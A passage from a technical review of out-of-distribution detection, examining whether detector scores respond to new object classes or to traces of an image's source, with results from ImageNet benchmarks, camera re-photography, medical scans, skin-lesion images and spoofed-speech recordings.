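On these five datasets, without added distortions, DART's average FPR95 is 16.0%, which may be too low for a detector of new classes. If contaminated pictures scored like ordinary ImageNet pictures, a perfect class detector would accept 95% of them. At the measured contamination rates, it would accept 57% of Places, 19% of ImageNet-O and 24% of Textures, so its average would be 20% even if it accepted nothing from the other two datasets. DART must therefore reject some pictures of known objects that such a detector would accept.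 This doesn't prove that DART responds to a picture's source, because many of those objects may be small or in the background, where a lower score is reasonable.

DART's design makes it a real possibility, though. As test images arrive, the method keeps one running average of the features of images it classifies as ID and another for those it classifies as OOD, then scores each new image by its relative distance to the two averages. In the main tests, half of every batch came from ImageNet and half from a single OOD dataset. DART could therefore separate the halves using any consistent difference between the datasets, even one unrelated to class.

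## Do the scores respond to new classes or to new sources?

Benchmarks with corrected labels, such as NINCO, can still mix new classes with new sources, so researchers have also built tests that change mainly one of the two.

### New classes from ImageNet's own source

Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD to add new classes while changing the image source as little as possible. They took the classes from ImageNet-21k, whose images came from the same collection process as those in the standard 1,000-class ImageNet.

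Yang and colleagues spent most of their effort removing classes that weren't clearly new. ImageNet takes its class names from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy. They removed every class above or below one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes in that hierarchy, such as "frozen dessert", which includes "ice cream". They also removed all living things, because WordNet's biological categories are inconsistent: "herbivore" contains pictures of cattle but isn't connected to the class "cattle". They then spent 20 hours comparing sample pictures to avoid lookalikes such as the viola and the violin, and another six removing mislabelled images. This left 31,807 images in 637 classes.

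The manual comparison covered only classes that share a direct parent with an ImageNet class, as "coffee maker" does with "microwave", to keep the work manageable. The new classes are therefore close to the known ones in both meaning and source, and this alone makes them harder to detect.

The researchers tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. This report has not yet described four of them. Max-Logit is the largest raw output, and Max-Cosine uses the angle between the features and each class's weights. Before computing a score, ReAct caps unusually large feature activations, and ASH-B removes a large share of all feature activations.

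The table gives average AUROCs. In the first two columns, the ID images are ordinary ImageNet test pictures. In the last two, they show ImageNet's classes in new styles, either as art, cartoons, origami and toys (ImageNet-R) or as sketches (ImageNet-Sketch). OpenImage-O contains hand-checked images of new classes from another photograph collection.

| Score | ImageNet vs OpenImage-O | ImageNet vs ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R vs ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-Sketch vs ImageNet-OOD |
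|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 48.0% | 46.4% |
| Max-Logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 40.4% | 41.0% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8% | 80.7% | 36.3% | 38.0% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 35.9% | 31.8% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 46.2% | 41.8% |
| ReAct | 82.7% | 63.4% | 35.0% | 36.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0% | 64.8% | 37.8% | 30.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.0% | 59.3% | 36.9% | 26.3% |

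On OpenImage-O, ViM beat MSP by 4.3 points and ASH-B beat MSP by 5.5. On ImageNet-OOD, ViM matched MSP, and ASH-B did slightly worse than MSP. The best score there, Max-Cosine, beat MSP by 0.9 points.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the newer scores gained their advantage from differences in source. Among images on which the scores disagreed, they found that ViM tends to flag those that look like textures, and ASH-B those that look like text. OpenImage-O seems to have more texture-like images from unfamiliar domains. But its classes may also be further from ImageNet's in meaning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of source.

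Wang and colleagues make a cleaner comparison by testing each score on the two kinds of shift separately. For new classes, they used pictures from ImageNet-21k, divided into easier and harder sets by how closely the classes resemble ImageNet's. For known classes, they used ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet pictures with added noise, blur and other damage. The table gives each score's AUROC for separating these pictures from ordinary ImageNet pictures, using one ResNet-50.

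| Test set | MSP | Max-Logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes, new styles (ImageNet-R) | 80.5% | 86.7% | 87.0% |
| Known classes, damaged pictures (ImageNet-C) | 64.6% | 67.9% | 68.1% |
| New classes, easier | 80.2% | 80.3% | 79.8% |
| New classes, harder | 75.0% | 75.1% | 75.0% |

Energy is noticeably better than MSP at flagging artwork and damaged pictures, but no better at flagging new classes. This supports Yang and colleagues' conclusion without comparing two different sets of new classes. It also suggests that part of energy's large advantage on the older CIFAR-10 benchmarks came from differences in source.

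Wang and colleagues count the improvement as a success because they think a detector should flag both kinds of shift, so they recommend Max-Logit and energy. Yang and colleagues see little practical benefit in such scores over MSP.

### Known classes in a new style

Every AUROC in the last two columns of the first table is below 50%, so the scores tend to rate a painting or sketch of a known object as more OOD than a photograph of a new one. A score that responded only to class would do as well in these columns as on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

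ImageNet-R is a severe test, since origami differs from a photograph far more than one camera's pictures differ from another's. Yang and colleagues tried to allow for this by matching images by their visual distance from the closest ImageNet picture, which they measured with an encoder trained without labels on a different photograph collection. They then divided ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 subsets each, grouping images with similar distances, and fitted a line relating distance to AUROC.

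More distant subsets were easier to detect, as expected. But at a given distance, energy, ViM and ReAct detected ImageNet-R more easily than ImageNet-OOD. Energy's line started at an AUROC of about 86% for ImageNet-R and 77% for ImageNet-OOD. For MSP, the starting points did not differ significantly.

This matching is only as accurate as the encoder's distances. If the encoder is less sensitive to style than to subject, an ImageNet-R picture at the same measured distance may actually be more unusual. The result shows that these scores respond to style more strongly than the encoder does, but it can't show that the two sets contain equal amounts of change.

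Yang and colleagues also give an example of a much smaller change. They zoomed in on an ImageNet photograph of an ostrich, which a ResNet-50 had classified correctly with nearly 100% confidence. The classifier still recognised the ostrich with 98% confidence. Before the zoom, the picture ranked as more familiar than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images on every score they tried. Afterwards, that share was 95.3% for MSP, 83.7% for energy and about 61% for both ViM and ReAct. This is one picture, and they don't say how typical it is, but it shows that a score can change a lot when the prediction barely changes.

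### Scores on untrained networks

Stojnić and colleagues found that early layers respond to source traces, but they compared only trained networks. Yang and colleagues tested whether OOD scores from untrained networks respond to changes in an image. They gave five ResNet-50s random weights and computed seven scores for ordinary, altered and new-class images.

An untrained network has not learned any classes, so they argue that its scores should not separate one group of images from another. On ImageNet-OOD, the AUROCs were around 50%, as expected. But the scores flagged heavily blurred images as OOD and rated very noisy ones as more in-distribution than ordinary ImageNet images. Results were similar for two other architectures, except for ViM on one of them.

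Even random filters respond to differences between neighbouring pixels, which blur reduces and noise increases, so a score can be sensitive to image quality without training. But Yang and colleagues tested only the most severe damage, so an ordinary change of camera could have a much smaller effect.

The check also gives some evidence that ImageNet-OOD's pixel statistics are not very different from ImageNet's. If they were, an untrained network would probably have detected the difference too.

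More surprisingly, untrained networks tended to score ImageNet-R pictures as more familiar than ordinary ImageNet pictures, while trained networks scored them as less familiar. Training must have reversed the response to artwork, so the untrained filters alone can't explain how trained networks score it.

Wang and colleagues trained a network on some of CIFAR-10's classes and recorded its largest activation at each stage. Images of the held-out classes produced much the same early activations as images of the known classes, and differed only in later layers. Images from some other datasets, such as SVHN's house numbers, differed from ID data in the early layers but were closer to it in later ones. This fits the idea that early layers respond mainly to source and later ones to class, although SVHN also differs in class.

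### Counting known classes from new sources as ID

Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, included known classes from other sources in the ID test data. They reason that the main goal of machine learning is to generalise beyond the training data, so a detector shouldn't penalise a classifier for this.

One benchmark used a small network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits. Its in-distribution data included 10,000 MNIST test digits, 26,032 house numbers from SVHN and 9,298 scanned digits from USPS. The new classes were letters from notMNIST and clothes from FashionMNIST, both similar in style to MNIST.

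With only MNIST digits as ID data, MSP had an AUROC of 88.8% on the letters and 99.4% on the clothes. With the other digits included, these fell to 32.5% and 39.7%. The combined AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for the MNIST digits and the added digits, weighted by the number of images in each group, so we can calculate the AUROC for the added digits alone. If both tests used the same network, the added digits scored as more familiar than the letters only about 17% of the time, and than the clothes about 23% of the time.

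The researchers also built a score from the first layer alone, using the average and spread of each filter's output. These statistics contain very little information about which object an image shows. But in the ordinary test, with only MNIST digits as ID data, this score had an AUROC of 99.8% on the letters and 99.9% on the clothes, better than MSP. So a score can be nearly perfect on that benchmark without being able to recognise new classes.

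MNIST may exaggerate the problem, because its digits are so uniform that almost any other picture has unusual pixel statistics. A similar benchmark built around CIFAR-10 includes ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes in its ID data. MSP still averaged 71.6% there on the two closest sets of new classes.

Yang, Zhou and Liu then tried to remove the source's effect from the score. Their score, SEM, estimates how unusual an image's late features are and subtracts the part that the first-layer statistics explain. On the full-spectrum digits test, it averaged 88.5% on letters and clothes, compared with 36.1% for MSP. But the late features alone gave 87.3%, so most of that gain came from how the researchers modelled those features rather than from the subtraction. The subtraction helped more with the photographs and textures in the benchmark, raising the average from 60.8% to 69.7%.

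### Measuring both shifts by degree

These experiments treat each image's class and source as either familiar or new, but both kinds of shift vary in degree. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that no clear line separates an OOD image from an unusual ID one. They measured how much each image differed from ImageNet in subject and in style.

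Long and colleagues used CLIP, which turns pictures and captions into comparable feature vectors. They learned a rotation of those vectors that puts information about the subject in the first half and about style in the second. To find it, they changed either the subject or the style of a caption and adjusted the rotation so that a new subject mainly affected the first half and a new style mainly affected the second. They then applied the rotation to pictures and used the two halves to measure separate distances from ImageNet, one for subject and one for style.

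Long and colleagues sorted 11.6 million ImageNet-21k pictures into eight levels of semantic shift and eight of covariate shift. To add more extreme styles, they also generated pictures in 51 styles, including papercut, stained glass and pixel art. They tested eight scores on one ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The table gives the average change in AUROC, in percentage points, for each additional level of shift. A positive value means the pictures became easier to flag.

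| Score | Photographs: semantic | Photographs: covariate | Generated: semantic | Generated: covariate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | +5.6 | −2.0 | +2.3 | +0.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | +6.6 | −2.2 | +3.3 | +1.7 |
| ASH | +5.6 | −1.7 | +3.5 | +0.8 |
| Mahalanobis | +3.5 | −2.0 | +2.7 | +2.9 |
| GradNorm | +1.3 | −0.6 | +2.9 | −0.7 |

MSP's AUROC rose by almost 40 points from the lowest to the highest level of semantic shift. Most of the other scores improved by similar amounts, so they certainly respond to new classes. The exceptions were GradNorm, which uses the size of a network's gradients, and RankFeat, which removes the largest component of the features.

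In the photographs, greater covariate shift usually made new classes slightly harder to detect. Long and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar style makes it harder for the network to extract information about the subject. In the generated pictures, many scores instead flagged the extreme styles more readily. For the Mahalanobis score, each level of style had a slightly larger effect than each level of subject.

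Yang and colleagues claim that scores are more sensitive to covariate shift than to new classes. Much of their apparent disagreement with Long and colleagues comes from how large the shifts were. Yang and colleagues used ImageNet-OOD, whose classes are close to ImageNet's, and ImageNet-R, whose images differ drastically in style. Long and colleagues' photographs included classes very far from ImageNet's but, as they note, no drastic changes in style. A score that responds to both new classes and changes in style could produce both results.

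The two scales also aren't comparable, because one level of style needn't equal one level of subject. The separation between style and subject is imperfect too. Using only the style half, Long and colleagues named ImageNet's 1,000 classes correctly 7.3% of the time. That's far below the 67.5% they got from the subject half, but far above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

All the photographs came from ImageNet-21k, which was collected the same way as ImageNet. This is a bigger limitation for the question of source. Long and colleagues also defined style with words such as "sketch" and "blurry", which probably don't capture compression settings or original resolution. We can therefore learn more from their photographs about variation within a source than about a change of source.

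The generated pictures come from a new source, and most scores flagged them more easily than photographs with little semantic shift. Long and colleagues suspect that the scores were responding to patterns left by the image generator. If they're right, the scores were again responding to a trace of the source, one that the study's measure of style had missed.

### The same pictures through a real camera

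Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, changed the source of 2,000 ImageNet pictures by displaying them on a large screen and photographing them with different light sensitivities, shutter speeds and apertures, with the room lights on or off. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs. Each one shows the same thing as its original, so any change in a score must come from the camera, the screen or the lighting.

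The scores they plotted for these photographs ranged from typical ID values to typical OOD values. Any threshold would therefore have misclassified many of the photographs, whether all of them were counted as familiar or all as unfamiliar.

Baek and colleagues also compared the average score for each camera setting with the classifier's accuracy. With MSP and the closely related ODIN, pictures tended to score as less familiar at settings where accuracy was lower. ViM showed this pattern less consistently, and its scores moved back toward familiar as accuracy approached zero. This resembles ViM's failure on Bitterwolf and colleagues' plain rectangles, since some of the worst photographs had lost most of their visible detail.

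On five benchmarks of new classes, however, ViM did better than the other scores. Baek and colleagues take this to confirm that recent scores detect semantic shift well, but the evidence is weaker than that because some of the benchmarks, including OpenImage-O and Textures, also change the source. On ImageNet-OOD, which mostly avoids changing the source, ViM had no advantage over MSP.

### When is flagging a new source a mistake?

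The experiments show fairly consistently that many scores respond to changes other than new classes. Whether this is a fault depends on what the detector is for. In new-class detection, an image is ID if it belongs to a training class, regardless of its source or the classifier's prediction, while in failure detection it is ID only if the classifier labels it correctly. Images from new classes count as failures because the classifier has no correct label for them.

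New-class detection suits someone who wants to collect examples of unfamiliar objects and train a model on them. Misclassified pictures of known objects don't help with that. Failure detection suits someone who wants to know when not to trust a prediction and doesn't much care why it's wrong.

Three groups argued for failure detection in 2023. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues wanted a common benchmark that takes the classifier's accuracy into account. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues also argued for detecting errors, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. In *Unified Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Averly and Chao defined the task separately for each model, so that a detector should accept what that model gets right and reject everything else. According to Yang and colleagues, all three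 groups found that newer OOD scores were no better than MSP at this task.

Yang and colleagues' own results are consistent with this. On ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD together, MSP had a failure-detection AUROC of 86.9%, compared with 84.1% for Max-Logit and 82.5% for ViM. MSP has an advantage at failure detection because it is the classifier's estimate of the probability that its answer is right.

But Max-Logit had been slightly better than MSP at detecting new classes, and new classes count as OOD in both tasks. Yang and colleagues explained the reversal by separating the known-class images that the classifier labeled correctly from those it got wrong. In each AUROC below, the first group is ID and the second is OOD.

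| Comparison | MSP | Max-Logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct known vs new class | 86.9% | 86.3% | 85.4% |
| Misclassified known vs new class | 54.7% | 61.8% | 62.4% |
| Correct known vs misclassified known | 86.4% | 77.7% | 76.2% |

These figures imply that the classifier was right about 76% of the time on ImageNet. Max-Logit's AUROC for new-class detection is therefore 0.76 × 86.3 + 0.24 × 61.8, or 80.4%, while MSP's is 79.2%. Max-Logit's whole advantage comes from rating misclassified pictures as more familiar than MSP does. This raises its new-class detection score, but in failure detection it lets more errors through.

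Under both definitions, a detector should accept a known object that the classifier recognises. Yang and colleagues set each detector to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD and measured the share of correctly classified pictures it also rejected. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, MSP rejected 18% and energy 19%. On ImageNet-R, these shares rose to 42% and 61%, and the nearest-neighbour score rejected 83%. These rejections are mistakes under both definitions, so a detector's response to a new source can't always be defended as a warning that the classifier will fail.

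### When accuracy survives and when it collapses

ImageNet-ES shows what each standard requires. A ResNet-50 correctly classified 86.3% of the original pictures, about 79% of the photographs taken with the best camera settings, and about 5% of those taken with the worst. In both sets of photographs, the source changed but the correct labels stayed the same. For 1,000 photographs of each kind, an ideal detector would do the following.

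| Purpose | Best settings (79% correct) | Worst settings (5% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Detect new classes | Accept all 1,000 | Accept all 1,000 |
| Detect failures | Accept 790, reject 210 | Accept 50, reject 950 |
| Detect a change of source | Reject all 1,000 | Reject all 1,000 |

With the best settings, a detector that rejects every photograph from the new source prevents 210 errors but discards 790 correct answers. With the worst settings, it prevents 950 errors and discards only 50 correct answers. Rejecting everything from a new source is therefore a good way to catch failures only when most predictions from that source are wrong.

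A score could do better by responding to how much the camera has degraded the picture. Suppose it ranked every photograph taken with the worst settings as more OOD than every one taken with the best, and ranked the photographs within each group at random. Its AUROC for failure detection across all 2,000 photographs would be about 88%, even though it used no information about their classes. If it didn't separate the two settings either, its AUROC would be 50%.

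The new-class standard looks least useful in the second case. It requires a detector to accept photographs that the classifier almost always gets wrong, so anyone using it would need a separate way to catch bad images. But under failure detection, whether a photograph should be accepted depends on the model. With the camera's automatic exposure, a standard ResNet-50 was right on 32.2% of the photographs, and the largest version of DINOv2 on 84.3%. A detector should therefore reject many photographs for ResNet-50 that it should accept for DINOv2.

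Wang and colleagues take a position between the two. They want classifiers to work regardless of source, but they also want a detector to flag covariate shift where performance suffers, as when a car trained on daytime scenes drives at night. Their measure, outlier-aware accuracy, counts an accepted picture as a success if the classifier named it correctly, and a rejected OOD picture as a success if the classifier would have got it wrong. Averaged over all thresholds, the score was 0.661 for MSP, 0.658 for Max-Logit and 0.655 for energy. The differences are tiny, but Max-Logit and energy no longer have the advantage they had when Wang and colleagues rewarded detecting any shift.

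### Do these scores measure the right thing?

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that the problem lies in the scores themselves, not only in the choice of test data. Some scores, they argue, measure uncertainty about the class and others measure distance in feature space, and neither is the same as being OOD. A blurred picture of a known animal might be hard to classify without being from a new class. A new kind of animal might have features very close to those of a known one, because the classifier never had to learn the difference.

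On this view, some errors will remain at any threshold. Li and colleagues also argue that larger models, more data, and training on OOD examples don't fix the mismatch. This is a useful challenge to the hope that better encoders will solve the problem, especially since the comparisons by Yang, Long and Baek and their colleagues computed OOD scores on fairly small networks trained on ImageNet. But a score that measures the wrong thing can still be useful. Long and colleagues' results show that distance and uncertainty often increase as the subject becomes less familiar.

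Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, raise another difficulty, which is that a single score isn't enough to identify the kind of change that caused it. They tested energy, Mahalanobis and other scores on networks trained on CIFAR-10. The scores separated CIFAR-10 from most other images well, but values for different kinds of OOD images overlapped heavily. Identifying the kind of change from the score was much less accurate than detecting a change.

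Jaziri and colleagues also prove that, for almost any single-number score, different collections of images can have exactly the same distribution of scores. For example, if some pictures of new animals and some badly lit pictures of known animals all score 5, one can swap some of the first for an equal number of the second without changing how many pictures score 5. Nobody could then tell the original collection from the changed one by their scores alone.

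They use this to argue for describing each image with several measurements. The proof doesn't quite establish that this will help, because the same construction works for any set of measurements whose values different images can share. Extra measurements help only if their values differ between the kinds of change a detector actually encounters, such as a new animal and a badly lit photograph of a known one.

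## Does it happen with medical scans, sound and text?

Hospitals leave traces in their scans, just as cameras do in photographs. Most of the evidence beyond ordinary photographs comes from medicine, partly because developers often train a medical model on scans from a few hospitals and then use it in others.

### Scanner, site and protocol traces

An MRI scanner records radio signals from the body, and their strength has no standard unit, so the same brain can look brighter on one machine than on another. CT has a standard intensity scale, but its noise and sharpness still depend on the machine and its settings. The protocol, or instructions for taking a scan, can change an image even more. For example, fluid looks dark in a T1-weighted MRI scan and bright in a T2-weighted one.

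In a chest X-ray, the beam can enter through the patient's back or front. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* notes that the two views look different because of the patient's position and the spread of the beam. Staff often send the beam through the front when patients are too ill to stand, so the view can also be a clue to how ill someone is.

Processing also leaves traces in the data. *Histogram- and Diffusion-Based Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Huijben, Amirrajab and Pluim, 2023) reports that every brain scan in a competition dataset had the same spike in its intensities. The spike came from the edge of the mask that separates the brain from the rest of the head. Scans masked with different software might not have it.

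These differences also affect measurements taken from the scans. *Detect, Quantify, and Incorporate Dataset Bias* (Wachinger et al., 2018) cites a study of a large Alzheimer's collection. In that study, a person's measured brain volumes varied about ten times as much between scans on different machines as between repeat scans on one machine, even though all the sites had adopted the same optimised protocol.

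Wachinger and colleagues then tried dataset classification on brain scans. They pooled scans of 12,207 people from 15 public datasets, and a classifier identified the right dataset 73.3% of the time, compared with 6.7% for random guessing. In *Quantifying Confounding Bias in Neuroimaging Datasets with Causal Inference* (2019), they say the classifier used only the volume and thickness of brain structures, mainly in healthy people. It therefore had no direct access to the noise or texture of the scans.

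Some of its accuracy probably came from differences between the people. Brains shrink with age, and some of the datasets come from studies of ageing and others from studies of children and young adults. Leaving out patients doesn't remove this difference. *Detect and Correct Bias in Multi-Site Neuroimaging Datasets* (2020), a later version with 17 datasets and 35,320 people, reached 71.5%. Two of its datasets are much larger than the rest, which makes the result harder to compare with guessing.

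### Chest X-ray models that used the hospital

In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) showed that a disease classifier can exploit differences between hospitals' X-rays. They trained networks on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images. Knowing the hospital therefore helped a lot in predicting the diagnosis, and a separate network could identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of the images.

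The pneumonia model had an AUROC of 93.1% on new images from Mount Sinai and NIH, the two sources of its training data, but 81.5% on images from Indiana University. AUROC measures how well the model ranks patients with pneumonia above patients without it. Ranking patients by source alone, with every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, would have given 86.1% on the combined test set.

Scores could also drop at a third hospital because its cases are harder, so Zech and colleagues varied the share of pneumonia cases in each training source. When both sources had the same share, the model did about as well in Indiana as on its own test data. When one source had ten times the share of the other, the model did better on the training sources but not in Indiana. This is good evidence that the model had learned to use the hospital as a shortcut.

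*AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) reports the same problem in models that detect COVID-19 from X-rays. Researchers had often taken the positive X-rays from one collection and the negative ones from another, so a model could get the diagnosis right by recognising the collection. A model trained this way had an AUROC of 99.5% on held-out images from the same collections and about 70% on images from elsewhere. Maps of the pixels that influenced its answers highlighted the edges of the image and the lettering that marks the patient's left or right side.

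More recent work suggests that large public X-ray collections are still easy to tell apart. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports almost perfect accuracy in identifying which of four collections an image came from, compared with 25% for guessing. Its example images all have text printed on them, which may have been almost enough to identify the source. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) also found that several kinds of model could identify the source of chest X-rays. It notes that the original images in one collection, PadChest, are smaller than those in the others, so resizing could leave a trace like the one in web photographs.

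None of these X-ray studies measured an OOD score, although a shortcut like this could raise MSP on unfamiliar images.

### A detector that uses only brightness

*Solving Sample-Level Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images* (Frolova, Vasiliuk and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector that needs no neural network. It resamples every scan to the same spacing, scales the intensities to run from 0 to 1, and calculates the share that falls into each of 150 equal ranges. These 150 numbers are the scan's intensity histogram. The OOD score is the Mahalanobis distance from this histogram to those of the training scans.

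A histogram of a scan's intensities doesn't record where they occur. A row of four points with intensities 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 has the same histogram as 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1, so shuffling all the points in a scan wouldn't change a score computed from its histogram. If a scanner raises the two lower intensities to 0.2, the histogram changes even though the anatomy doesn't.

Frolova and colleagues compared this detector with six others based on neural networks. The networks had learned to outline either lung nodules in chest CT scans or vestibular schwannoma, a type of tumour, in brain MRI scans. The table shows some of the AUROCs. The ensemble consists of three networks. SVD compresses a network's features and measures the distance to the nearest training scan.

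| Main change from the training scans | MSP | Ensemble | SVD | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest CT: new scanners, same task | 50.5% | 54.7% | 59.2% | 99.4% |
| Chest CT: heads instead of chests | 64.6% | 84.2% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Brain MRI: new scanner and protocol, same task | 75.5% | 79.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Brain MRI: new tumour type, same scanner model | 36.4% | 46.5% | 93.3% | 100% |
| Average over all 11 test sets | 57.5% | 70.3% | 84.7% | 99.7% |

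The histogram's average was far above the neural detectors' averages, which ranged from 44.9% to 84.7%. A detector can score almost perfectly on these 11 test sets without locating any organ or tumour, so we can't conclude from a high score on them that a detector recognises unfamiliar disease.

Some differences between histograms reflect anatomy, because heads and chests contain different amounts of bone and air. But Frolova and colleagues tested histograms of brain scans from healthy people, divided into six groups by scanner manufacturer or protocol. A simple classifier given only the histograms identified the right group 98.9% of the time, so the histograms also contain clear traces of the scanner and protocol.

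The new-tumour result is harder to interpret. Frolova and colleagues removed some differences in source by keeping only scans of the same MRI type and from the same scanner model as the training data, but the scans still came from another collection, whose hospitals may have used different settings or processing. They note that their COVID-19 test scans could also differ from the lung-nodule scans in scanner and protocol as well as disease, and they call for a benchmark that separates these causes.

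On the new chest CT scanners, the histogram was almost perfect while MSP was at chance level. A histogram can thus find a trace that a network's OOD score doesn't respond to, so a strong histogram result isn't evidence that neural scores rely on brightness.

Flagging those chest scans would have been useful, because the network's score for detecting nodules fell from 0.73 to 0.34 on them. On the brain scans from a new scanner and protocol, the network's outlines were nearly as good as before. Their overlap with the experts' outlines fell only from 0.907 to 0.878, where 1 is perfect. The histogram separated both sets from the training source almost without error, so its high AUROC shows that the source has changed but not whether the network has stopped working.

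### When unfamiliar medical images look more familiar

Out-of-distribution scores were reversed for the surgical instrument classifier described earlier, which was overconfident about "graspers" in frames of robotic surgery from the EndoSeg18 dataset. Gutbrod and colleagues compared nine scores based on the network's class outputs across all the EndoSeg18 frames and found an average AUROC of 33.71%, well below chance. MSP reached 34.6% and energy only 14.4%.

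This may be because most of the EndoSeg18 frames were close to the grasper class in the network's feature space. Gutbrod and colleagues think the classifier tends to use that label for any instrument that doesn't clearly belong to another class. But the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 94.8% on the same frames, so their features still differed from the training data in other ways.

This reversal can't be attributed to the change of source alone, because the classes changed too. The training frames show standard instruments in human gallbladder operations, while EndoSeg18 shows robotic instruments in kidney operations on pigs, and some of its frames contain several instruments at once.

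The scores also reversed on smoky images from the training hospital, with an AUROC of 23.8% for MSP on frames with moderate smoke. These frames show known instruments, but the comparison is flawed because four of the five operations used for the smoky test frames were also in the training set, while the clear ID test frames came from one operation that was not. The network may have scored the smoky frames as more in-distribution because it was trained on images of the same patients under the same lighting.

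Brain scans are a clearer case. Gutbrod and colleagues trained a network on T1-weighted scans to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. They tested it on T2-weighted scans from the same group of people, and separately on T1-weighted scans from a scanner left out of training. The last column shows scans of stroke patients from other hospitals.

| Score | T2 scans, same people | New scanner, known classes | Stroke patients, other hospitals |
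|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 19.4% | 54.5% | 63.3% |
| Energy | 19.8% | 47.9% | 55.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 100% | 92.6% | 94.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 100% | 97.6% | 96.3% |
| ViM | 100% | 97.6% | 98.2% |

MSP and energy rate the T2 scans as much more familiar than the ID scans. The diagnoses haven't changed, so new classes can't explain this reversal. Some T2 scans come from people whose T1 scans were in the training set, which might make them more familiar, but T1 and T2 scans look so different that this probably isn't the main reason.

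Of the tests here, the new scanner comes closest to changing only the source of the data. MSP and energy barely respond to it, but the other three scores respond strongly. Mahalanobis scores almost as high when only the scanner changes as it does on stroke patients (94.7%), so the stroke result is weak evidence that it can detect an unfamiliar disease. The benchmark has no stroke patients from the training hospitals, so we can't tell how much the lesions contribute to that result.

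Gutbrod and colleagues found that scores based on features outperform scores based on class outputs across their medical benchmarks, while the opposite tends to hold for ordinary photographs. They suggest that medical images vary less, which may give them more compact features. Differences in source are another likely reason. In the five new-tumour domains of the pathology benchmark that also changed the scanner or staining, Mahalanobis averaged 65.3% and MSP 55.5%. In the two that kept the original scanner, the averages were 58.1% and 56.9%, so Mahalanobis's lead fell from 9.8 points to 1.2. The comparison is rough because the tumour types also differ between the two groups, but it supports the idea that some of the advantage comes from detecting a new source.

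### Red ink, black ink

A score can also miss an obvious change. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant, using only pictures without rulers, ink marks or colour charts. They then tested 40 detectors on pictures with ink or charts. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which is similar in colour to a lesion, than for black ink. The title refers to a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

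Pictures with red marks might differ from pictures with black marks in other ways, so Anthony and colleagues recoloured the charts while keeping their texture. They turned red, orange and yellow charts black, and gave green, blue, black and grey charts the average colour of a lesion. If some other feature of the pictures had caused the effect, the charts that were originally red, orange or yellow should have remained easier to detect.

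Instead, the advantage moved with the colour. Before the swap, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 96.7% for charts with lesion-like colours and 95.4% for the others. After it, the AUROC was 96.1% for the newly lesion-coloured charts and 93.8% for the newly black ones. This is strong evidence that colour matters, but the effect is only about two points. Anthony and colleagues ran the swap on charts, not ink, so it doesn't show that colour explains all of the much larger difference for ink.

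They tested the role of training more directly with chest X-rays. They trained one set of networks to recognise enlarged hearts in ordinary X-rays, where the heart looks bright, and another set on copies with the heart darkened. They then added small bright or dark squares to the test images. The Mahalanobis score detected bright squares better when the training hearts were bright, and dark squares better when the training hearts were dark. So what a classifier learns to look at affects which changes its OOD score can detect.

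Their explanation relies on the division by variance that made a small scanner trace look large in the worked example. In the skin-lesion network, ink colour tended to change the features in directions where the training data varied a lot, so a black mark could add little to the distance and go undetected. The correlation between a direction's variance and its sensitivity to ink colour was 0.47, which supports the explanation but does not rule out others.

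Missing these marks can let errors through. The classifier's accuracy fell by about 20 points on pictures with purple ink and 9 points on pictures with black ink. Anthony and colleagues took the marked and unmarked pictures from the same acquisition domain, so this doesn't test a new source. It raises a separate concern that the same score may respond strongly to a harmless change of scanner and weakly to a mark that causes errors.

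### Silence in recordings

In sound, silence is one of the clearest traces of a recording's source. ASVspoof is a series of competitions to distinguish real speech from speech a computer has generated or altered. In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) found that the real recordings in the ASVspoof data tended to have longer silences at the beginning and end than the fake ones.

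They trained models to detect fake speech using only the length of the silence at the beginning. The best had an equal error rate of 15.1%, where guessing would give 50%. The equal error rate is measured at the threshold where a detector rejects real speech as often as it accepts fake speech. When they cut the silences and retrained an established detector that analyses the sound itself, its equal error rate rose from 3.6% to 15.5%.

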